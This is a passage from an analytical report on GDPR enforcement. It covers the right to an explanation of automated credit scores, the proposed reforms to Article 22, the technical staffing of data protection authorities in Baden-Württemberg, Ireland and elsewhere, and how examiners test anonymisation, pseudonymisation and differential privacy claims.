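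The agency can still choose which counterfactual to give. It could also truthfully say that she would have passed with an income of €4,000 or after 25 years at the same address. Neither would help her much, and a company that wanted to avoid arguments about its payment data might prefer to mention income. An authority should therefore ask why a company chose its counterfactual, as well as whether it is true.

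A true counterfactual can also leave out a factor that affected the score. Suppose the agency deducts 30 points from everyone in the applicant's district and does not mention it. Her real score is 290, and with no missed payments it would be 410, which is still a pass. An investigator who removes the missed payments and sees the refusal become an approval will conclude that the explanation is correct. The investigator will find the deduction only by comparing the scores themselves, changing the address while leaving everything else the same, or reading the code.

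### What an authority has to be able to do

Taken together, the two judgments call for several skills that an authority may not need for a complaint about unwanted marketing.

- Investigators have to work out who really decided. This means analysing lending records to see how closely refusals follow the score, and finding out whether staff ever overrule it.
- Someone has to find the profile the company actually used. A company may hold several versions of a model and of a person's record, so this takes experience with databases and logs.
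- Someone has to recalculate the result and vary the inputs. A spreadsheet is enough for the formula above. A machine-learning model needs a copy that runs, or supervised access to the company's own system.
- The authority has to judge claims of secrecy. EU law protects a trade secret only if people in the field do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. An investigator unfamiliar with credit scoring cannot easily tell whether a factor is really secret.
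- The authority has to decide how much to pass on. It might let the applicant know that missed payments counted most while withholding the exact weight, or use other people's scores for a check without showing them to her.
- Finally, it has to write an order specific enough for an outsider to enforce.

No single person needs all of these skills. A lawyer and a data analyst could probably handle a conventional credit score together, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. An authority with the budget could do the same, but it would still need to know enough to tell the expert what to examine and to notice if the expert asks for the wrong thing. The Vienna expert's minimum list, for example, included a formula that the CJEU did not regard as an explanation.

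### Whether the right exists, and whether it is the right remedy

Until 2025, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. They noted that the legislators had considered making the right binding but left it only in the recital. They also relied on the phrase "the logic involved", which appears in both Articles 13 and 15. A notice under Article 13 comes before any decision, so there the phrase can only mean how the system works in general. If it means the same in Article 15, a rejected applicant is entitled to no more than that.

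Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps the person use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one can always separate a system from its decisions. Many systems always produce the same result from the same data, as the formula in the scoring example always gives 320 from the same three numbers, so anyone who knows how the system works and what data went into it can explain the result.

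The CJEU largely agreed with Selbst and Powles. It found "a genuine right to an explanation" covering both how the mechanism works and the result for the person concerned. Much like them, it reasoned that someone who does not understand a decision cannot properly contest it. It used recital 71 to interpret the binding articles, which answers the objection that the recital has no force of its own. Wachter and colleagues were still partly right to be cautious, because the right covers only decisions under Article 22 and trade secrets can still reduce what a person sees. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, proposed counterfactual explanations, a type of answer the court later suggested, as something companies could provide whether or not the law required it.

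Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a different objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), which the judgment does not resolve. They doubted that individual explanations were a good remedy, even if people had a right to them, because most people lack the time and knowledge to use them and a system can harm a group in ways that no single member can see. They preferred to rely more on other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments, certification and design duties, which deal with the system before it harms anyone.

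The scoring rule above illustrates their point. Suppose two people each earn €1,800 and have never missed a payment. One has lived at her address for three years and scores 402. The other moved a year ago and scores 394. The agency can correctly tell the second that she would have passed after three years at the same address. From that explanation, she cannot tell whether the rule turns away large numbers of students and recent immigrants, or whether time at an address predicts repayment well enough to justify that. Only someone with many applicants' records could find out.

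Individual explanations can still be useful to an authority. The mismatch at Dun & Bradstreet came to light because one customer kept asking, and an impact assessment written by the company would probably not have mentioned it. The best use of a complaint may be as a reason to examine the whole model, though this takes an authority longer than answering the complainant. Whether ordinary people can do much with the explanations they receive is a separate, empirical question.

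### How other laws differ

Laws elsewhere entitle people to different amounts of information about automated decisions. The table also includes Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which creates a separate right to an explanation.

| Law | What a person can get | Decisions covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, EU | The procedure and principles applied to their data | Solely automated, including scores on which others rely heavily | In force |
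| AI Act, Article 86, EU | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Those based on listed high-risk systems, even if a human decides | Unclear before December 2027 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | Those without meaningful human involvement | In force since February 2026 |
| Privacy regulations, California | The purpose and logic of the system and the outcome for them | Those where technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement | Existing users must comply by 1 January 2027 |
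| Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea | An explanation, and in serious cases a right to refuse the decision | Fully automated | In force since March 2024 |
| Privacy Act, Australia | A description in the organisation's privacy policy | Automated ones, and those in which a program plays a substantial and direct part | Applies from 10 December 2026 |

The UK reform loosened the limits on automated decisions more than the duty to explain them. Companies there no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent to make decisions by algorithm, except where sensitive data are involved. The right to meaningful information about the logic remains in the UK's version of the GDPR, but British courts may take the 2025 judgment into account without having to follow it. The UK regulator could therefore accept a less detailed explanation than the Austrian one can.

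California's rules give people the right to opt out of some automated decisions and the right to learn the logic used. A business in California may leave trade secrets out of its answer. Under the GDPR, an outside body examines a business's claim that information is a trade secret. South Korea's law is closest to the GDPR in giving individuals an explanation on request.

Australia's new duty is the weakest of these for individuals. An organisation must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or substantially help to make, if those decisions could significantly affect people. The duty does not require the organisation to tell a rejected applicant anything about her own case. But it also covers cases where a human makes the final decision, and it gives the regulator a public statement to compare with what the organisation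 does.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions made by people. If a bank employee turns down an applicant partly because of a high-risk scoring system, the applicant could ask for an explanation even if the employee gave the recommendation serious thought. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, so a phone operator could have to explain the role of a score it bought from somebody else. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it mainly covers decisions that the GDPR's right to an explanation excludes because they are not solely automated.

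It is less clear when people can use Article 86. The duties for high-risk systems were postponed because standards, guidance and national authorities were running late, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it has formally applied since August 2026. But it depends on systems being classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the postponed chapter. Someone who invoked the right before December 2027 would probably first have to argue that it already applied.

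### The proposed rewording of Article 22

The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments on which the EU institutions have yet to agree, would also change Article 22. The Commission proposed replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. A company can currently rely on the contract exception only if the automated decision is necessary, and one can argue that it never is if an employee could have made the same decision. The proposal would rule out this argument.

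In their February opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for clearer wording on automated decisions to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound". Kaufmann (2026), in *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*, reports that they welcomed the aim of clarifying the exceptions but objected to restructuring the article. They wanted to keep the general prohibition that the court had confirmed in SCHUFA. The difference is partly presentational, because both versions allow automated decisions on the same three grounds. But a prohibition with exceptions makes it clearer that the company has to justify itself, and courts tend to interpret exceptions narrowly.

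The member states seem to have accepted part of what the authorities wanted. The campaign group EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the first compromise text because the text appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. A draft that the Council of the EU circulated in May 2026 referred again to a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but kept the Commission's point about contracts. Its preamble adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. A draft report from the Parliament's civil liberties committee would remove several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR, according to *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026).

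The change would have made it easier for the Austrian customer's phone operator to defend an automated check on a €10 contract, but it would not in itself have affected her right to an explanation. A separate amendment on access requests could matter more to people in her position. The May draft would let a controller refuse a request, or charge for it, if the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention. One of the examples in the preamble is a request intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". The EDPB and EDPS had already warned against treating requests as abusive because they serve purposes other than data protection, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. People often want an explanation because they are thinking of going to court. If the example stays in the final text, companies could allege abuse in response to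 such requests, and an authority would have to settle that dispute before it could look at the model.

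## Staff counts, surveys and interviews

Authorities need people who can work with data to recalculate a credit score or search a hospital file for patients who stand out. It is hard to say how many they employ, because staff and budget totals do not separate analysts who can test software from lawyers who advise on it. One attempt to count such analysts dates from 2020, two years after the GDPR took effect.

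### The count of 2020

*Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (2020) is a report by Brave, which makes a web browser that blocks advertising trackers. For the report, Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner wrote to 28 national authorities (still including the UK's), 17 German state authorities, and the authorities of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. They asked how many full-time staff with an IT background worked on investigations or enforcement, not counting anyone who only looked after the authority's own computers.

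The 45 authorities in the EU and the UK that supervised companies had 305 technical specialists between them, including unfilled posts, an average of fewer than seven each. Germany's federal and state authorities together had 101, Spain 36, France 28, the UK 22 and Ireland 21. Greece reported 12, but five of them had not started work because of the pandemic. Six of the 28 countries had more than ten specialists on paper, and five had more than ten at work. Half of the national authorities had five or fewer, including Poland's, which had two for a country of about 38 million people.

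These numbers probably overstate how many people could have tested a privacy tool. Ryan and Toner included policy, research and certification roles that dealt with technology. The UK's 22 included several managers, a data ethics adviser and a postdoctoral fellow in AI, as well as the officers who investigated cyber incidents. Many authorities also had other duties, such as government transparency, that took up some of these people's time.

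Staff counts exclude the outside consultants that the authorities of Austria, Belgium, Cyprus and Latvia relied on. A lack of technical staff may be part of the reason Austria's order to Dun & Bradstreet was vague, though a lawyer could also have written a more precise one.

Authorities that led more cross-border cases did not always have more specialists. The EU's case-management system listed 127 cases with Ireland as lead authority and 87 with Luxembourg, which had six specialists. Spain had six times as many specialists as Luxembourg but led 41 cases. The system undercounted cases because it left out some complaints and sometimes combined several matters in one entry. Still, the mismatch is large, and it matters because the lead authority's technical findings can bind all the others.

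Brave has an interest in the subject because it sells its browser on privacy, and the document includes a page advertising the browser. But the authorities themselves supplied the numbers, and a generous definition of a specialist would make any shortage look smaller, which runs counter to Brave's argument that there were too few.

### One computer scientist among sixty

*The General Data Protection Regulation* (Petrlic, 2019) gives an inside account of the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, a German state of 11 million people. The authority had about 60 employees, of whom one was a computer scientist and three others had a technical background. These four were responsible for nearly 400,000 companies, about 100,000 each, as well as the state's public bodies. Petrlic cites a 2015 survey of German authorities that found similar numbers elsewhere.

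Petrlic doubted that most authorities could judge privacy tools. In a 2015 report on privacy engineering, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, expected authorities to assess such tools and advise companies on which to use. According to Petrlic, this would take computer scientists with a strong background in privacy, whom most authorities did not have. ENISA's list of techniques included computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results. Petrlic thought that only differential privacy was in practical use by 2019, and that the others were still "state of research". The GDPR requires controllers to take account of the state of the art, so developers did not know which techniques the law expected them to use, and the authorities were not well equipped to tell them.

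Impact assessments did not make up for the missing staff. In the GDPR's first year, the authority received none that Petrlic considered solid. Most were little more than lists of security measures. Petrlic suspected that this was because the data protection officers who often write them do not usually understand new technology well enough to analyse its risks. An authority that receives such a document has to find out for itself what the system does.

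Petrlic also gives an example of lawyers and engineers reaching different answers. When a customer asks a company to delete her data, lawyers insist that the company must remove the data from its backups too, since the GDPR makes no exception for backups. But deleting one person's records from a backup is difficult, if possible at all, and a backup is useful only if it stays intact. An authority that consulted only lawyers could order a company to do something it had no practical way of doing.

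This is one technical specialist's account of one authority, and the specialist thought computer scientists played too small a role. The judgement that no impact assessment was solid is hard to check, but the staff numbers are easier to trust and low enough to make the rest of the account plausible.

### Complaints and other work in Baden-Württemberg

The authority now has 67.5 full-time posts and five departments, one of them for technical data protection and data security. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *41. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), the authority's annual report, includes statistics on its work. (LfDI is the German abbreviation for the state's commissioner.)

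| Year | Complaints | Data breach reports | Checks | Consultations | Fine proceedings opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,757 | 2,030 | 111 | 3,842 | 233 |
| 2020 | 4,782 | 2,321 | 31 | 3,285 | 174 |
| 2021 | 4,708 | 3,136 | 10 | 2,206 | 136 |
| 2022 | 3,796 | 2,747 | 33 | 1,935 | 213 |
| 2023 | 3,817 | 2,913 | 71 | 1,682 | 185 |
| 2024 | 4,034 | 3,559 | 54 | 1,360 | 243 |
| 2025 | 7,673 | 4,059 | 33 | 934 | 314 |

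Complaints rose by 90% in 2025, to about 114 for each of the 67.5 posts. With the same number of posts, there would have been about 60 per post in 2024. If a full-time employee works 210 days a year, that leaves less than two days per complaint in 2025, even if all staff did nothing but handle complaints. In practice, some of them run a training centre, advise on draft laws or do administrative work.

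Breach reports also take up technical staff's time. If an authority with four technical employees, the number Petrlic gave for 2019, had to handle the 4,059 reports of 2025, and each report took one employee half an hour, the work would take about 250 working days. That is 30% of the four employees' year, which they could not use to examine systems on their own initiative. Petrlic notes that controllers reported many trivial breaches, such as an email sent to the wrong person, because they feared a fine for not reporting.

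Complaints to other German authorities rose similarly, by 58% in Hessen and by more than 67% in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to BvD's *Mehr Beschwerden, mehr Datenpannen, immer mehr Komplexität* (2026). BvD, the German association of data protection officers, used the figures to argue against relaxing companies' duty to appoint such officers, but it took them from the authorities' own publications.

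The reason for the sharp rise in complaints is less clear. Tobias Keber, Baden-Württemberg's commissioner, sees it as a sign that people care about how others handle their data. Ireland's authority noticed that more people were using AI tools to write to it, and warned that these tools often produce inaccurate or invalid requests. If AI tools account for much of the increase, the number of well-founded complaints may have grown more slowly than the total, but the authority would still have to read every complaint to identify them.

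### Whether complaints crowd out examinations

Some officials interviewed by the FRA said that complaints left them no resources for investigations on their own initiative. Statistics from Baden-Württemberg's authority only partly support this. Its checks fell from 54 to 33 in 2025, when complaints nearly doubled, and the authority says that complaints and more complex tasks are using up its capacity. It also carried out few checks in 2020 and 2021, when complaints were high. But it carried out only 33 in 2022 too, with half as many complaints as in 2025.

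*Baden-Württemberg* (2026), an article by the German campaign group Digitalcourage, explains the pattern as a staff shortage after 2018, then pandemic restrictions, then a recovery from 2022 once the authority had more staff. The shortage does not fit the 111 checks made in 2019, the most in any year since 2017. The figures do not distinguish a short visit to look at a shop's cameras from a month spent on a complex database, so fewer checks need not mean less examination.

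The decline in consultations has even less to do with the rise in complaints, because consultations have fallen every year since 2018, including years when complaints also fell. Digitalcourage attributes the decline to guidance and training that answer common questions for many organisations at once. Standard guidance is a reasonable way to save time, but it is less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a particular file is anonymous.

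Fine proceedings rose by 29% in 2025, but the cases the authority chose to describe in its annual report mostly needed little technical work. An estate agent had kept a man's details for 16 years after sending him a single offer. A police officer looked up a woman's photograph in the population register for private reasons and had to pay €3,500. A car dealer paid €120,000 after copies of customers' identity cards fell off a waste lorry. The technical department's chapter has ten headings, including tracking in apps, websites and emails and a data leak at fire brigades, but none mentions anonymisation or credit scoring. The report covers only a selection of the authority's work, so the department may have worked on both.

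Interviews and surveys can reveal what staff counts leave out, such as why an authority postponed an investigation. Officials who want bigger budgets may exaggerate their shortages, but surveys can also understate shortages because some authorities do not reply. Authorities with no one who understood information technology may have been less inclined to answer Raab and Szekely's survey about how they handled it. If so, the survey would have made authorities look better equipped than they were.

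### The planned cut

In 2026 Baden-Württemberg's governing coalition of Greens and Christian Democrats (CDU) decided to shrink the state's data protection authority. Scheibchen (2026), in *Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen*, reports that the draft budget would cut 27 of the authority's 67.5 posts, or 40%, over three years, while other parts of the central administration would lose 5%. The first 5.5 posts would go in 2027. Digitalcourage writes that 42 posts would remain, but 67.5 minus 27 is 40.5.

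A cut to 40.5 posts would leave the authority with about 189 complaints per post at the 2025 level. If complaints fell back to the 2024 level, there would still be about 100 per post, compared with 60 in 2024. According to a petition cited by Scheibchen, the state already has the fewest posts per inhabitant of any German state, about six per million. The cut would reduce that to between three and four.

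The government's stated reason is that Germany will pool powers over data protection supervision. In December 2025 the federal and state governments agreed to reform the supervision of private organisations by the end of 2027, partly by concentrating powers in the federal commissioner's office. In August 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, put forward a bill that would let the joint conference of German authorities take binding decisions by majority, give research projects spanning several states a single authority, and make one state authority's examination binding on the others. The federal government welcomed the general idea and promised its own proposal, but it saw constitutional problems with mixing federal and state administration and pointed out that EU law requires each authority to be completely independent.

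According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *„Aufgeblähte Behörde“* (2026), the CDU considers the authority oversized, with nearly 70 posts, some of them highly paid.

Keber replied that the authority needs six more posts and that the planned savings would drastically curtail people's right to complain and breach EU law. The Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz (2026), a German privacy association, accepted that the way supervision is organised was open to discussion but argued that weakening supervision would violate EU law and the constitution. The state parliament's finance committee nevertheless approved the authority's budget on 12 November. Parliament's final vote is due on 16 December 2026.

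Pooling makes sense for technical work. In 2020 Germany's 101 specialists were spread over 17 authorities, about six in each, and a common laboratory would make better use of them. But the cut removes posts without moving them to such a laboratory. Scheibchen reports that nothing had yet relieved the state authorities of any work. The agreed reform also covers only private organisations, so the commissioner would still supervise the state's schools, police and public hospitals.

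The states and the federal government disagree on the shape of the reform. In December 2026 the state data protection authorities criticised the federal outline and preferred the Bundesrat's bill and their own proposals, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026). The authorities have an interest in keeping their powers, but it still seems unwise to cut staff on the basis of an unsettled reform.

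### Ireland's growth

Ireland's authority, by contrast, has grown. It had about 140 staff in Brave's count, and *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*, a summary by McGinley, Brennan and colleagues at the law firm Matheson, reports 295 in 2025. The authority plans to grow further in 2026.

A simple comparison of Ireland's caseload with Baden-Württemberg's would be misleading. Ireland's 16,160 new cases in 2025 include queries, and only 3,385 went on to formal complaint handling. That is about 55 new cases or 11 formal complaints per employee, compared with 114 complaints per post in Baden-Württemberg. But Ireland supervises many of the world's largest technology companies, and has been the lead authority for 1,927 of the 2,189 cross-border complaints it has received since 2018. One such complaint can take far more work than a dispute about a neighbour's camera.

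Few complaints to Ireland's authority are mainly about technology. The largest group, 42%, concerned access requests, and most of these arose from another dispute, such as one with an employer or over money. Half of the reported data breaches were letters, emails or other messages sent to the wrong person. The authority needs caseworkers and lawyers for this work, and hiring engineers would not shorten the queue much. An authority that hires according to its complaints will therefore have few engineers, however many staff it has.

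The largest cases still move slowly despite the increase in staff. The authority reached ten inquiry decisions in 2025 and had 87 inquiries open at the end of the year. At that rate it would need almost nine years to finish them, even without new inquiries, and it opened three in 2025. The 45% increase in new cases also slowed its responses to individuals. A smaller authority would presumably have done worse, though these figures can't confirm that.

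The Irish authority also did work that did not arise from complaints. It recorded 498 supervision contacts with multinational technology companies in 2025, and it initiated 57% of them. Many of the contacts concerned AI products. It also made 13 site visits, all to small organisations, such as a solicitor's office and a doctor's practice, that had not answered its letters or a person's request. The number of site visits is therefore a poor measure of technical examination, at least in Ireland.

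### Money or will

Ryan and Toner blame weak enforcement on national governments underfunding the authorities. Campaigners such as noyb, which files many complaints itself, put more weight on slow procedures and authorities' reluctance to act. A bigger budget would do little to improve enforcement by an authority that does not want to investigate.

There is good evidence that data protection authorities were underfunded in 2020. Half of the national authorities received €5 million a year or less from their governments. Estonia's received €750,331, with no increase that year, and Portugal reduced its authority's budget between 2018 and 2020. An authority with such a small budget can hardly afford a laboratory, or lawyers for a long court case against a large company.

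The UK fits the argument badly, although Ryan and Toner use it as an example. Its authority's budget doubled from €30 million to €61 million between 2018 and 2020 and was the largest of any authority's. Only 22 of its 680 staff, about 3%, were technical specialists. The French authority had 28 on about a third of the budget, and in Ireland specialists made up 15% of staff. Money cannot explain these differences. Authorities choose their own staff under the GDPR, so they partly decide how many engineers they have. The Baden-Württemberg authority, which had four technical people among its 60 staff in 2019, also made that choice at least in part.

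Authorities can hire only engineers who will accept public-sector pay. In 2020, ten of the 22 technical posts at Germany's federal authority were vacant. Ryan and Toner recommended competitive salaries, but an authority that followed this advice would attract more of the criticism the CDU makes of highly paid posts in Stuttgart.

Comparing the number of fines with the number of specialists shows little about how authorities handle privacy tools or scoring models, because a country can impose many fines without examining any technology. Slovakia imposed far more fines than Ireland in 2025, but it had one specialist in 2020, while Ireland had 21. The comparison mixes two years, and the Slovak fines were very small on average. Any study that measures enforcement by counting fines will have the same difficulty, even if it finds that authorities with more specialists impose more fines.

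Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers of users' data to China and a lack of transparency. TikTok appealed and persuaded the court to suspend the orders that came with the fine. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings and the authority's right to impose fines, but it left the amount for a later judgment and proposed that the authority reconsider its orders. Ryan and Toner had argued that authorities hesitate to act against large companies because they cannot afford to defend their decisions. The Irish authority was willing to act against TikTok, but a year after its decision it still had to keep lawyers on the case.

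Old cases and cross-border cooperation also take staff time. Of the 2,569 formal complaints Ireland's authority concluded in 2025, 1,691 had arrived before the year began. Its staff also reviewed 158 draft and revised decisions from other countries' lead authorities, 40% more than in 2024. More funding can reduce the backlog, but each case still has to go through the required steps.

A shortage of money explains why authorities start few examinations better than it explains why they employ so few engineers. It may well explain both in a country like Estonia in 2020, but the small number of engineers at the UK's authority that year was mostly a matter of priorities. If Baden-Württemberg's authority loses 40% of its posts, it will be harder to blame a lack of technical examinations there on a lack of will. Whether it protects its technical department from the cuts would be one sign of its priorities.

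### How authorities organise technical work

Authorities with technical staff arrange them in different ways. In 2020 the UK authority had one unit for technology policy and innovation, and another for responding to cyber incidents and investigating them. The people who followed new privacy tools were therefore not the ones who investigated, so what they learned may not have reached the cases. Baden-Württemberg has put its technical staff in one department, which handles its own complaints alongside the departments for health, schools or private companies. This work gives a technical department experience, but also a share of the rising number of complaints.

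Some authorities have set up units specifically for algorithms. The EDPS now has one for AI, and since 2023 the Dutch authority has had a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms among the country's regulators. Such a department can notice when several sectors use the same scoring method and share what one regulator has learned with the others, without examining every system itself. It needs staff who understand models, but fewer than a laboratory would.

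Small authorities have more reason to buy in help, as Austria, Belgium, Cyprus and Latvia did in 2020. A consultant can bring skills that an authority needs only twice a year, too rarely to keep a specialist on staff busy. But someone at the authority still has to write the instructions and judge the result. A consultant who also works for the companies under investigation may have a conflict of interest. The authority also gains less experience than if its own staff had done the work.

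Ryan and Toner proposed a permanent technical investigation unit at the EDPB's secretariat, with some staff on loan from national authorities. The Board has instead set up a pool of outside experts who work on individual projects for the authorities. The pool costs less and suits tasks with a clear end, such as writing a testing tool or a training course. It is less suited to long investigations, because the experts who examined a system may have left by the time a court asks how they did it.

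German authorities already share some technical work through their joint conference. In June 2025 it published guidance on technical measures for developing and running AI systems, and in October on systems in which a language model draws on a collection of documents to answer questions. Baden-Württemberg's authority has also built an online guide to the authorities' AI publications. Such documents help a hospital or software company that wants to follow the law, and they spare 18 authorities from writing the same advice, but they do not establish whether a particular system complies.

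The Bundesrat's bill would make one state authority's examination count for the others. If Schleswig-Holstein's authority, which had more technical specialists in 2020 than most national authorities, tested a commercial anonymisation program, a hospital in Stuttgart would not need a second test of it. The hospital's own file would still need checking, because the same program can protect the patients in one set of records and leave many in another identifiable.

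## How a privacy tool can be tested

An examiner tests a claim of anonymity by trying to learn something about a particular person from what the controller released. Since 2014, when the EDPB's predecessor issued an opinion on anonymisation, the EU's authorities have asked whether someone can single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. According to the EDPB's opinion on AI models (2024), the data may count as anonymous if nobody can do any of these. Otherwise the controller has to evaluate the risk of identification thoroughly.

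The EDPB's July draft of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) turns the test's three questions into criteria that data pass or fail. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Once final, the guidelines will replace the 2014 opinion, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. Controllers that assessed their data under the old opinion will not have to start again.

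### A table that passes one test and fails another

A common standard for tables, k-anonymity, requires every combination of characteristics that an outsider might know to appear in at least k rows. Suppose a hospital releases nine records after removing the names and replacing birth years with decades.

| Row | Born | Sex | District | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950s | Female | North | Depression |
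| 2 | 1950s | Female | North | Depression |
| 3 | 1950s | Female | North | Depression |
| 4 | 1960s | Male | North | Asthma |
| 5 | 1960s | Male | North | Diabetes |
| 6 | 1960s | Male | North | Heart failure |
| 7 | 1970s | Female | South | Diabetes |
| 8 | 1970s | Female | South | Diabetes |
| 9 | 1970s | Female | South | HIV |

An outsider might know someone's age, sex and district. Each combination of these appears three times in the table, so the table is 3-anonymous. The examiner then applies the three questions to it.

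**Singling out.** No one has a unique combination of age, sex and district. Under the draft guidelines, however, every value in a record counts, including the diagnosis, which makes rows 4, 5, 6 and 9 unique. The examiner still has to ask whether anyone could use a unique row to recognise a person. The man's own doctor could recognise him, but a neighbour who knows only his age could not.

To test for linking, the examiner looks for another dataset that records the same characteristics, such as a sports club's list of members with their birth dates and addresses. A woman on that list who was born in 1953 and lives in the North district matches three rows of the tested data, so the examiner cannot tell which is hers.

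**Inference.** Anyone who knows that she was one of the patients can tell that she has depression without knowing which row is hers, because all three women have it. This is possible even though rows 1 to 3 contain no unique record. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which a controller publishes only the number of diagnoses for each combination of sex, birth year and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these details about a person, and knows that the data include that person, can still infer the diagnosis.

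A stricter rule could require at least two different diagnoses in each group. Rows 1 to 3 would fail that rule, but the woman in row 9 could still work out from her own diagnosis that the other two women in her group have diabetes.

The check is quick even for a large file. The analyst groups the rows by the characteristics an outsider might know, then counts the rows and the different diagnoses in each group. In the earlier example of 40,000 patients, replacing exact admission dates with quarters left 12,800 combinations, or about three patients each. If one patient in five had the same condition, chance alone would produce about 110 groups of two and 23 groups of three in which everyone had it. An examiner who counted only unique rows would miss these groups.

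### Who could exploit the leak

Whether a leak makes the table personal data depends on who could use it. This follows from *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU's judgment of September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, argued that it did not have to tell people about a recipient of their data if the data were anonymous for that recipient. The court rejected this because the SRB could identify the people when it collected their data. The recipient's own duties still depend on whether it could realistically identify anyone.

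The hospital would therefore have to tell its patients about the research company even if the company could not identify any of them. The EDPB regards the file as personal data for the company too if the company is reasonably likely to pass it on and the next recipient may well be able to identify patients.

The likelihood of identification does not have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. It may be insignificant because identification is impossible, takes disproportionate effort, or is against the law. The draft guidelines limit how far a controller can rely on these reasons:

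- A recipient that lacks the skills to identify people could hire someone who has them.
- A promise in a contract does not count as a legal prohibition, and can only supplement technical measures.
- A legal prohibition is not enough if there is good evidence of a concrete risk that people will ignore it.
- Controllers should be cautious about arguing that nobody would be interested, since motives change and people can identify someone by accident.

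The examiner therefore lists everyone who might get hold of the table, including curious employees and hackers, and asks what each of them already knows. In one of the Board's examples, a research institute with a table much like the one above concludes that the leak does no harm because nobody likely to obtain the table would know which patients were in it. An examiner should test that reasoning. If the table covers every patient a hospital admitted last year, anyone who knows that a neighbour was admitted knows that she is in it, but they cannot be sure if it covers only a random one in ten.

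Controllers can skip this analysis by assuming that somebody could carry out any attack that works. This "simplified approach", as the Board calls it, is cautious and may lead a controller to treat anonymous data as personal. The Board adds that third parties cannot use it to prove that data are personal. This presumably applies to authorities too, so an examiner who shows that a table leaks information would still have to show who could realistically exploit the leak. In a case against the hospital, the technical part may take a day, but establishing who has the knowledge to exploit the leak may take much longer.

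### Reversing the codes

In pseudonymised files, the codes that replace names or patient numbers need a separate check. The EDPB adopted guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025 and consulted on them until the end of February (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*). That version predates the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*.

The examiner asks how the hospital made the codes. Suppose it put each six-digit patient number through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a string of characters and that nobody can run backwards. There are only a million six-digit numbers, so a laptop can calculate the code for each in a few seconds and match the results to the file. Adding a long secret key to each number before hashing prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The examiner also checks who has access to the key, and whether the hospital uses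 the same codes in other files, which would let a recipient combine the files.

Codes can also identify people without revealing a name. In another of the EDPB's examples, several websites send an advertising company codes based on the characteristics of visitors' devices. The company does not know who the visitors are, but it uses the codes to follow them from site to site and choose which adverts they see. The visitors are still identifiable, because the company can tell them apart and treat them differently.

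### Published totals and differential privacy

Totals can also reveal an individual's data. The draft guidelines describe a company that publishes the combined salaries of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. An examiner who looked at only one of the documents would miss this.

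Differential privacy is a way of limiting such leaks even when the publisher does not know what else an attacker has. The publisher adds random noise to each result, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. The parameter ε (epsilon) says how close "almost" is. For every possible result,

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person's data)

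and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means more noise and better protection.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that a certain man is in a register of psychiatric patients. A result published with ε = 1 can multiply these odds by at most 2.718, which would raise the chance to about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the limit is e^8, or about 2,981, which could raise the chance to about 97%.

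The table below shows this limit for several values of ε. The last column covers a simple case where the hospital publishes one count, such as the number of patients with HIV, after adding the standard type of noise for counts. It shows how often someone could recover the exact count just by rounding the published number.

| ε | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% | Chance that rounding gives the exact count |
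|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 39% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 63% |
| 4 | 36% | 86% |
| 8 | 97% | 98% |

The middle column shows the worst case, and most attackers would learn less, but a company that advertises differential privacy with ε = 8 still promises very little protection. An examiner who checks only whether the company uses differential privacy will miss this, and needs to ask at least three more questions.

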